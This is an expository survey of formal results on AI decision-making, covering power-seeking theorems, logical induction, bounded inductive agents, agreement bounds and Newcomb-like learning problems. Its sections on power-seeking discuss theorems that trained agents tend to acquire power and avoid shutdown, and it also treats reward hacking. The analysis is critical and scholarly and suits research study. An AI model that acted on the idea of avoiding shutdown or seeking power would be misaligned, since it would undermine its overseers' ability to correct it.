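"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" does not prove Omohundro's claim that agents will acquire resources, but it conjectures that optimal agents with long horizons tend to do so. It also says that no one yet understands formally when agents that seek power in this sense would take it from others.

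More power is not always better, even for an ideal agent. In another of their environments, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is twice as likely to be optimal, so the state with less power is the better choice for most reward functions.

### The power to win the lottery

The tendency also depends on the agent's horizon. If the agent at the fork cares only about its next reward, it compares the two corridors and ignores the end states. Each corridor is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent goes right only half the time.

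A second limit is that a bounded agent may not be able to use the options it has. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues give an example with two states. The first leads to two end states that are easy to reach. The second leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With uniformly distributed rewards, any agent has a power of 2/3 in the first state. In the second, an ideal agent has a power of 3/4, but an agent that has not found the two special actions has only 1/2. Moving from the first state to the second would therefore increase the ideal agent's power and reduce the bounded agent's.

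This reversal can happen only if the agent falls far enough short of optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that actions that seek power for an optimal agent also do so for an epsilon-optimal one if the difference in power is large enough. For example, suppose an agent's power in any state is at most 0.05 below the ideal agent's. If the ideal agent has 1/12 more power in one state than in another, this agent also has more power in that state. In the lottery example, the agent falls short by 1/4 in one of the states, so the order can change.

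### Agents that do not optimize

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent choose well. They considered any rule that takes parameters, such as a list of utilities, and returns a choice. Their argument depends on whether swapping those parameters around can change the rule's choice.

In this example, Pac-Man can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows the number of assignments for which each rule is more likely to choose survival (either fruit), more likely to choose death, or equally likely to choose each.

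| Rule | Survival | Death | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Usually take the highest, with some randomness | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Take any outcome worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth rule is a version of Simon's suggestion to accept anything good enough. It softens the tendency but does not reverse it.

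Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable from death to survival if some fixed swap of parameters turns every choice of death into a choice of survival. They proved that if $n$ such swaps always lead to different parameter settings, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour survival as favour death. The ghost's utility can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's, so $n$ is 2, which matches the first three rows. At the fork, $n$ is 3. The 2019 theorem showed only that at least as many settings favour the larger side as the smaller.

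A rule that ignores its parameters and always picks the ghost is not retargetable. Choosing at random is trivially retargetable, so the theorem has little to do with intelligence. A random chooser usually gets a fruit only because there are two fruits and one ghost.

An agent's competence matters when it has to learn how to reach an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so none of the reward changes they consider could retarget it to the rooms beyond. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and reach a sword, while the first room contains only a key. If the key is worth more, the agent may stay in the first room, but if the two values are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate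 that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

The result also depends on what the parameters describe. Suppose the player has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the parameters set the value of each final outcome, the player will usually climb down, because more outcomes can be reached that way. If they instead set an immediate reward for each action, and the player takes the action with the highest reward, it will climb down for only one in five arrangements of those rewards and die in the rest.

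So an agent can seek power without choosing optimally, but it must choose actions by their outcomes and be competent enough to reach the outcomes that power makes available. Without both, it may show no tendency to seek power, or may even tend to avoid it.

### Goals that fit the training

Counting all arrangements of rewards may be a poor guide to how a trained agent behaves, because training is meant to favour some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, training always placed the coin at the end of the level, so the same behaviour was optimal for "reach the coin" and "reach the end". An agent that had learned the second goal ran past the coin when researchers moved it.

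Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training has fixed the rewards of familiar states, but the rewards of unfamiliar ones can be rearranged without changing what the agent did in training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, the reward for shutdown can be swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent can then collect the original shutdown reward many times instead of once, so it prefers to carry on. If there are $n$ states it could revisit often enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when $n = 9$.

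The percentage describes a real agent only if training is equally likely to pick any goal that fits. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, and nothing in the proof supports it. Training might be much more likely to produce simple goals, or goals like the ones the designers had in mind. The proof also assumes that the agent has learned a goal at all, cares enough about the distant future, and cannot reach any familiar state from the new situation, and that there are finitely many states and actions.

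The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative. If the agent lost 1 point at every step and none by shutting down, it would shut down at once. The theorem therefore does not cover goals that amount to finishing a job as quickly as possible.

### Philosophers' objections

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose reward functions at random, and that some are more likely in practice than others. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show how likely a particular agent is to seek power.

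The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. According to Tarsney, Thorstad concludes that they do not establish what they are meant to and do not strongly support worries about an AI catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that the theorems rest on narrow assumptions. They usually assume that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, and some also describe its environment in considerable detail.

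Another philosopher, Gallow, raised the opposite worry, that the claim can become too easy to prove. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and we learn nothing by proving that it is. Gallow accepts that some aims are useful for most goals, but does not think power is one of them.

Tarsney tries to avoid both problems by defining power without reference to any particular goal. An agent chooses between situations, each of which lets it bring about certain lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). Its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger situation extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because it can improve on whatever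 lottery it would have picked in the smaller situation by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Tarsney answers the charge that these results are trivial by arguing that they predict risk-taking, since an agent that is certain to prefer the more powerful situation will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there. The results also apply to survival, if we suppose that a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have happened without it.

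But real choices rarely add options without removing others, and having more options does not by itself make a choice more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can go up or down, and a third outcome has a probability of 1/6 either way. Going up gives the first and second outcomes probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3. Going down lets the agent either swap these probabilities, to 1/3 and 1/2, or change them to 1/6 and 2/3. Yet the agent always goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and always goes down if it prefers the second. With random utilities, these preferences are equally likely, so going down is no more likely than going up.

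Tarsney also proved that any definition of power that makes it useful for most goals leaves some pairs of options unranked. In many situations, therefore, we cannot predict what an agent will do without knowing something about its goals. The whole analysis assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility without error, so it does not by itself extend the case for power-seeking to bounded agents.

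Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential threat needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a strong enough version. The theorems support this to some extent, because we can know that three quarters of reward functions favour the right branch without knowing how much an agent would give up to go there, or whether anyone else would be harmed.

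Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it wanted, so having less power would serve hardly any goal better.

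## 2016–2025: Belief and agreement when reasoning takes time

Tarsney's agents compare lotteries without error, so they must know everything that follows from their beliefs. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, and ordinary probability theory makes it too. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the problem using a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin. If the program instead calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, we are unsure only because we haven't done the calculation.

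Probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. A mathematical truth follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Giving this a probability of 10% breaks the law, although 10% is sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950.

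### Losing money to someone who has done the sum

The classical argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose money, called a Dutch book. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and no rain also 60%. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays \$1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

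Suppose someone gives each of the ten possible values of the digit a probability of 10%. These add up to 100%, but a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy the right ticket for 10 cents and collect \$1. The digit is the same in every possible world, so this 90-cent loss is as certain as the loss on the rain tickets. The bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other person lacks, as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, so a person would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every bookmaker.

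### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against bookmakers with limited time. Their reasoner posts a price between \$0 and \$1 for a share in each mathematical sentence. A share is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. On day $n$, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

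Traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is a program that works out its strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. To judge how a trader is doing, Garrabrant and colleagues look at the set of values

$$\left\{\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ consistent with }D_n\right\}$$

Here $T_i$ is what the trader bought and sold on day $i$, including cash, and $D_n$ is the set of theorems published by day $n$. Each $\mathbb{W}$ labels sentences true or false in a way that fits those theorems under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

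Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than \$5 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but can't prove either of them, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost \$5 in total and are worth at least \$10.

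Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute prices of this kind. In outline, it does the following on day $n$:

1. Take the first $n$ traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, and scale down their trades so that none can lose more than its budget.
2. Combine them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list.
3. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, however the sentences turn out, and post them.

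The combined trader gains less than \$1 in total over all time. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

Step 3 works only because a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence can mean "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would leave the market without a stable price. If the trader's orders have to pass smoothly from buying to selling, it does neither at some price.

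### What the prices learn

The good properties of a logical inductor all follow from this one condition. If the prices kept missing a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could make money from it forever, which the condition rules out. For example, every price must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability, so the reasoner becomes coherent.

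The inductor also learns faster than claims can be proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, and no general proof covers every input. Checking the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$ might take until long after day $n$. The inductor still learns to give that claim a probability close to 1 by day $n$, because such claims are easy to write down and have always turned out to be true.

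For remote digits of pi, the reasoner learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%, provided that no fast method can predict the digits better. It is also well calibrated, in that about 80% of the sentences it prices at 80 cents are true, provided that this proportion settles down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit determines whether a whole block is true. A price of 50 cents is right for every sentence, but after a long block of true ones, the reasoner looks badly calibrated because far more than half of the sentences it priced at 50 cents have been true.

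A logical inductor can also have beliefs about its own beliefs. If a sentence means "my price on day $n$ is below 80 cents", its price on that day ends up so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can tell which side it will fall on. The inductor also trusts its later judgement. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later think a sentence more than 95% likely, it gives that sentence a probability of at least 95%, even if the present price is low. Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from trusting its own proofs in this way, but the inductor's trust is only approximate, so it can still expect to do better than its later self on paradoxical sentences.

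In the limit, a logical inductor matches the universal prior at predicting data. It assigns every string of bits that the axioms leave open a final probability that is at least the same fixed fraction of the universal prior's. So an agent that starts without logical omniscience can still achieve coherence, calibration and Solomonoff's kind of learning from data.

### No deadline for the truth

But it recovers them only in the long run. The construction finds its prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify its running time, which depends heavily on the order in which it lists traders and possible prices. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

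Better engineering could make the algorithm faster, but no program can calculate in general how soon its beliefs will become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of \$1 if the sentence is a theorem. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem never settles at \$1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, but no program can decide this for every sentence. The final prices are limit computable, like an epsilon-optimal AIXI.

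If a program never halts but the axioms can't prove it, the inductor comes to assign a low probability to the program halting within any computable number of steps. But it never becomes certain that the program will run forever. No computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every general claim whose instances can all be verified.

### Hypotheses that keep their promises

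A logical inductor has no way to choose which sentences to reason about, and it doesn't choose actions. If an agent takes whichever action has the highest expected reward according to the inductor's prices, the prices for other actions can stay wrong, because nobody settles bets about actions the agent didn't take. In the same way, the agent on the island never found out that it would swim.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids such bets by using only the rewards the agent actually receives. In each round $t$, the agent picks an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, such as all those a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ for each round. The agent rejects a hypothesis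 in any round where $h_t$ is greater than $e_t$, and tests it in a chosen set of rounds $M$ by taking the recommended option.

The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. It must not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0$$

And if it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested that hypothesis and found that it breaks its promises. The record of the hypothesis,

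$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

must go to minus infinity over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects it. Since each test can lower the record by at most 1, the agent has to keep testing forever.

Bets on the digits of pi show how the two conditions work together. In each round, one option pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi, 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises $x_t$. Its record stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate is at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If no fast method can predict the digits, they average 0.5 in the rounds where the agent tests this hypothesis. Its record therefore keeps rising, and the agent's estimate must also reach 0.49. The same argument applies to 0.499 and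 to promises still closer to one half.

The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of $x_t$ and one half. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and the known amount when $x_t$ is above, with increasingly rare exceptions. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.9 from the digits overestimates by about 0.4 per test on average, so the agent can ignore it between tests.

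The conditions also make sense when the payoff depends on the agent's own program. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5, and a risky one pays 1 if the program would choose the safe option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was about to choose and so would prefer the other, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the safe option almost always. More generally, if a fast program can identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ in each round, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit and learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on a prediction of the choice.

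### An auction instead of a proof

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. A hypothesis that overpromises goes broke, then saves its allowance until it can afford another test.

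The agent uses the auction to judge hypotheses by their track record, so it avoids AIXI*tl*'s enormous search for proofs. If each hypothesis takes time of order $g(t)$, the agent needs only $g(t)$ times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, $g(t)$ alone is not enough.

Oesterheld and colleagues can construct their agent, which is rarely possible for a bounded-optimal program, but it may behave badly for an arbitrarily long finite period. It also considers only the reward for the current decision. Like the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues studied, it must keep testing whatever promises enough reward, so the guarantee is reassuring only if no test can do lasting harm.

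### Cooperation that tests cannot break

When two of these agents play a game against each other, many outcomes are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. Take any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than

$$\max_{a_i}\min_{a_{-i}}u_i(a_i,a_{-i}),$$

which is the most that player $i$ can guarantee by sticking to one action, whatever the other player does. Some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will then play with frequencies as close to that mixture as one likes. Conversely, no such agent averages less than this guaranteed amount in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the very simplest ones.

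In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee only 1 point by defecting, so two agents can settle into cooperating almost always, for nearly 3 points each. This cooperation can survive a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 4 points. Each agent has to keep testing that hypothesis, but if the other agent also defects in enough of those rounds, many of the tests bring only 1 point, which discredits the hypothesis. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises only 1 point always delivers that much, but the agents already expect more.

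The players care only about the current round, whereas in ordinary folk theorems for repeated games they cooperate for the sake of later ones. Other standard learning rules, such as those that minimize regret, always end in defection here. The theorem establishes only that some pairs of agents cooperate. It gives no reason to expect cooperation between two agents built separately, because their tests would not line up in the same way.

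### Agreeing to disagree

Reasoning also takes time when people try to settle a disagreement. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesians with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, the probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never reveal it.

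Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Alice and Bob want the probability that it is 1 or 4. Alice knows only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Bob knows only whether it is 4. The number is 1, so Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. They take turns to announce their probabilities:

1. Alice says 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said the same if the number were in the upper half.
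2. Bob says 1/3, which tells Alice that the number isn't 4.
3. Alice says 1/2 again. If she had known that the number was in the upper half, she would now have said 0. Bob concludes that it is 1 or 2, and his probability also becomes 1/2.

Bob had to work out what Alice would have said in each possible case. This is easy with four numbers, but Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long the conversation or the calculations may take.

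Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, builds on the answer that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in 2005. Aaronson asked only for approximate agreement, in which two estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$. Two agents with a common prior get there after a number of messages of order

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

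For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ that is about 1,000 messages, however much the two of them know.

The bound comes from tracking the average square of the estimates over all possible states of the world. After one agent announces an estimate, the listener's updated estimate uses at least as much information as the announced one, so the average square rises by the average squared difference between the two. If the two estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability $\delta$, the rise is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The average square can't exceed 1, so the agents can disagree this much for at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

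For $N$ agents, each pair agrees after on the order of $Ng^2/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ messages, where $g$ is the number of links between the two agents furthest apart in the network. Honest agents therefore still end up agreeing when the number of messages is limited, with a known loss of accuracy.

### Bayesian wannabes

Limits on calculation undermine agreement more. In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson studied "Bayesian wannabes", who try to estimate what they would believe if they had enough computing power. Two of them can have the same information and still disagree about a digit of pi because one has calculated for longer. Hanson showed that their disagreements come from their limits on computing, not from differences in information.

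Aaronson gave such agents a procedure that replaces exact calculation with sampling. To interpret a message, an agent samples situations the other might be in and estimates what the other would have said in each. But what the other would have said depends on the earlier messages, so the agent needs samples within samples. With $B$ samples at each of $T$ levels, the work grows like $B^T$. The agents also add a little random noise to their messages so that small sampling errors don't matter. If the agents take enough samples, a referee reading the conversation can't tell them from true Bayesians.

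The time needed doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with a power of $1/\varepsilon$. For two agents with a common prior and $\varepsilon=\delta=1/2$, which hardly counts as agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, Nayebi's version of the calculation gives an upper limit on samples and evaluations that has about 19 trillion digits. This limit is for one procedure, so bounded agents may be able to agree far sooner by another method.

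### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi uses this theory to ask how hard it is to align AI systems with people. In the final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), there are $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective $f_j$ gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states of a task. The agents are aligned when, for every objective $j$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

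$$\Pr\big(|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]|\le\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

Unlike Aumann and Aaronson, Nayebi doesn't assume a common prior. The agents are honest, update by Bayes' rule, and know what kinds of information the others have. They share each objective and disagree only about which states are likely. This notion of alignment is narrow, because the agents could all agree on the wrong expected score, or on an objective that leaves out something people care about.

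Nayebi proved that in the worst case, any method of communication needs a number of bits of at least the order of

$$MN^2\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

This holds even for agents with unlimited computing power. It therefore holds for bounded agents too, since an ideal agent could follow any procedure that a bounded one can. In the talk *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (2025), Nayebi argues that we should avoid whatever is already inefficient for ideal agents, and concludes that aligning AI to "all human values" will not work.

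The formula supports that conclusion only if the number of objectives, $M$, is astronomically large. With ten agents, a million objectives and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the formula gives about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, up to an unknown constant factor. That is a lot for human raters but very little for computers. Nayebi argues that $M$ could be as large as the number of possible states, which may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

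The number of states matters because the agents have no common prior. Nayebi's procedure for ideal agents takes a number of messages of order

$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

The first term is how much the agents must talk before a single prior could account for everyone's beliefs, and the second is how much more they must talk to agree. Coarse messages such as "high", "medium" and "low" work about as well as exact numbers. For bounded agents who have to sample, $D$ appears in the exponent of the time bound. If the number of states is exponential in the size of the task, the time bound is doubly exponential in that size.

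### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Nayebi claims that with large state spaces and limited samples, "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward function in ways its designers didn't want. The claim rests on a theorem about two agents whose priors differ only by a small amount $\nu$, all of it concerning a very rare state. They need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before either is likely to notice the difference. If $\nu$ is about $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of states, then with 100 states they need about $3\times10^{43}$ samples.

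This takes several assumptions:

- The agents can learn about each other's beliefs only by sampling from them.
- They use Aaronson's kind of sampling procedure.
- The disagreement concerns a state that is exponentially rare, which Nayebi chooses as a worst case.
- The objective is wrong in such a state, and an agent seeks that state out.

The theorem doesn't cover the last assumption, because it includes no agent that acts to raise its reward. Without such an agent, the rare state hardly matters, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and a state with a probability of $10^{-43}$ can change an expected score by at most $10^{-43}$. The state becomes dangerous only if an agent finds it and makes it common, as a reward-maximizing agent might. The theorem does show that random sampling won't reveal this danger in advance.

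Nayebi adds that the problem arises even for ideal agents, but neither the needle theorem nor the lower bound he cites shows that such agents would miss the needle. The bound, of order $MN^2(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$, applies to agents who shift their beliefs only gradually with each message and build a common prior in a particular way. It is large when the priors are far apart, whereas the needle theorem requires them to be almost identical. With $\nu=e^{-D}$, the term $D\nu$ is nearly zero.

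Nayebi's bounded agents can also evaluate an objective at any state they choose. With 100 states, they could score every state in 100 steps. They need the $3\times10^{43}$ samples only to learn how likely the other agent thinks the rare state is. Realistic tasks have too many states to check them all, since a situation with 1,000 yes-or-no features has about $10^{301}$. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of values and searching for failures in the states that matter most for safety, rather than covering all states evenly.

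## 2021–2026: Newcomb's problem for agents that learn

The boundedly rational inductive agents of the last section learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised this puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You see a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box containing either \$1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor studied you and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

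Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that you take it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability $R$ whether you take one box or both. The expected payoff is then $1{,}000{,}000R$ dollars for taking one box and $1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000(1-R)$ dollars for taking both. Taking one box is better when $R$ exceeds 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is \$900,000 for one box and \$101,000 for both.

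Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. The \$1 million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get \$1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules as

$$\text{evidential: }\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}(U\mid A=a)\qquad\qquad\text{causal: }\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}(U(a))$$

Here $U$ is your utility, and $U(a)$ is the utility you would get if something outside you set your action to $a$. Both averages come from your own model of the situation, which may be wrong. Sjölander complains that people on each side say their theory does better but don't define "better".

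### What the puzzle takes for granted

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions of the classical problem: you know the whole setup, including the predictor's accuracy, you have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and you play only once. Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor could work today by using statistical patterns in people's histories, and that you should then take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. You could not tell whether you were the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box, so Neal thinks even causal decision theory would recommend one box.

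In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020), whether you should take one box or both depends on how much more the predictor knows about you than you do. Hoang's predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to its estimate that you will take one box. If it knows only what you know, that estimate is the same whichever choice you make, and taking both boxes gains you \$1,000. Taking one box is better if you expect the estimate to be more than 0.001 higher when you take one box than when you take both.

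Hoang also explains that this difficulty never arises for AIXI, because how its environments behave depends on its actions but not on how likely it was to take them.

### When repetition removes the dilemma

An agent that learns by trial and error starts without any of the knowledge that Neal lists, but it doesn't need that knowledge if the predictor forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy. After enough rounds with a 90% accurate predictor, the agent has averaged far more from one box than from both, so it takes one box without knowing why that works. AIXI would learn this too if it tried both options, because "one box pays \$1 million nine times in ten" is among its hypotheses. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and found that they came to maximize expected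 utility, the principle usually cited in favour of taking one box.

The dilemma remains if the predictor forecasts the agent's policy, meaning the odds with which it chooses. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, consider this version more realistic for AI, since a program can pick its actions pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the odds. In their example, a manufacturer tests a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, and careful driving does better. But if the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, and careful driving does worse than it did in the test.

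Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller prizes. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: }10p\qquad\qquad\text{both boxes: }10p+5$$

and the policy as a whole earns $5+5p$ on average. The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at every $p$, both boxes pay 5 more than one. An agent that takes one box 99% of the time gets 9.9 from it and 14.9 on the rare occasions when it takes both.

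Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. Such an agent shifts towards taking both boxes, and its reward falls to 5. More computing power would not help, because the agent's estimates are already accurate, but they are for single actions and the reward depends on its whole policy.

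### Policies that look best from the inside

Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it ends up taking the action it estimates to be best and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time.

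An agent that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies, because it never finds out what reward the other actions would bring. If it has always taken one box and never tries taking both, it can keep earning 10. AIXI tends to stop exploring, which would be an advantage here.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In Death in Damascus, you choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts you will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a coin, which is worth 5 on average. But a common kind of learner can't mix the two cities evenly, because it takes the action that looks best 95% of the time and explores otherwise. While it favours Damascus, it gets 0.5 on average for going there and 9.5 for going to Aleppo. Eventually Aleppo looks better, the agent switches, and the same thing happens there.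 It never settles on either city, and it averages only 0.95.

Learners that give similar probabilities to actions with similar estimated values can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant where Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learners reliably found it if the randomness in their choices faded slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners cannot settle. Its only ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability, and learning tends to push the agent away from that policy when it gets close.

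Another of Bell and colleagues' games is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same odds as the agent, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock is optimal because every round is a draw, but it isn't ratifiable, since paper would beat the opponent's rock. Playing all three equally often is ratifiable but loses 3 points a round on average. In their experiments, a learner that explored 1% of the time kept switching actions, staying with each for longer and longer, and they conjecture that it never stops switching. Because it plays its current favourite 99% of the time, most rounds are draws and it loses only about 0.09 points a round, compared with 3 for the ratifiable policy.

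A learner can also settle on a ratifiable policy when a better ratifiable one exists. Suppose an agent and its copy each get a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. An agent that starts by choosing A less than a third of the time finds that B gives a higher average reward, and may settle on B permanently.

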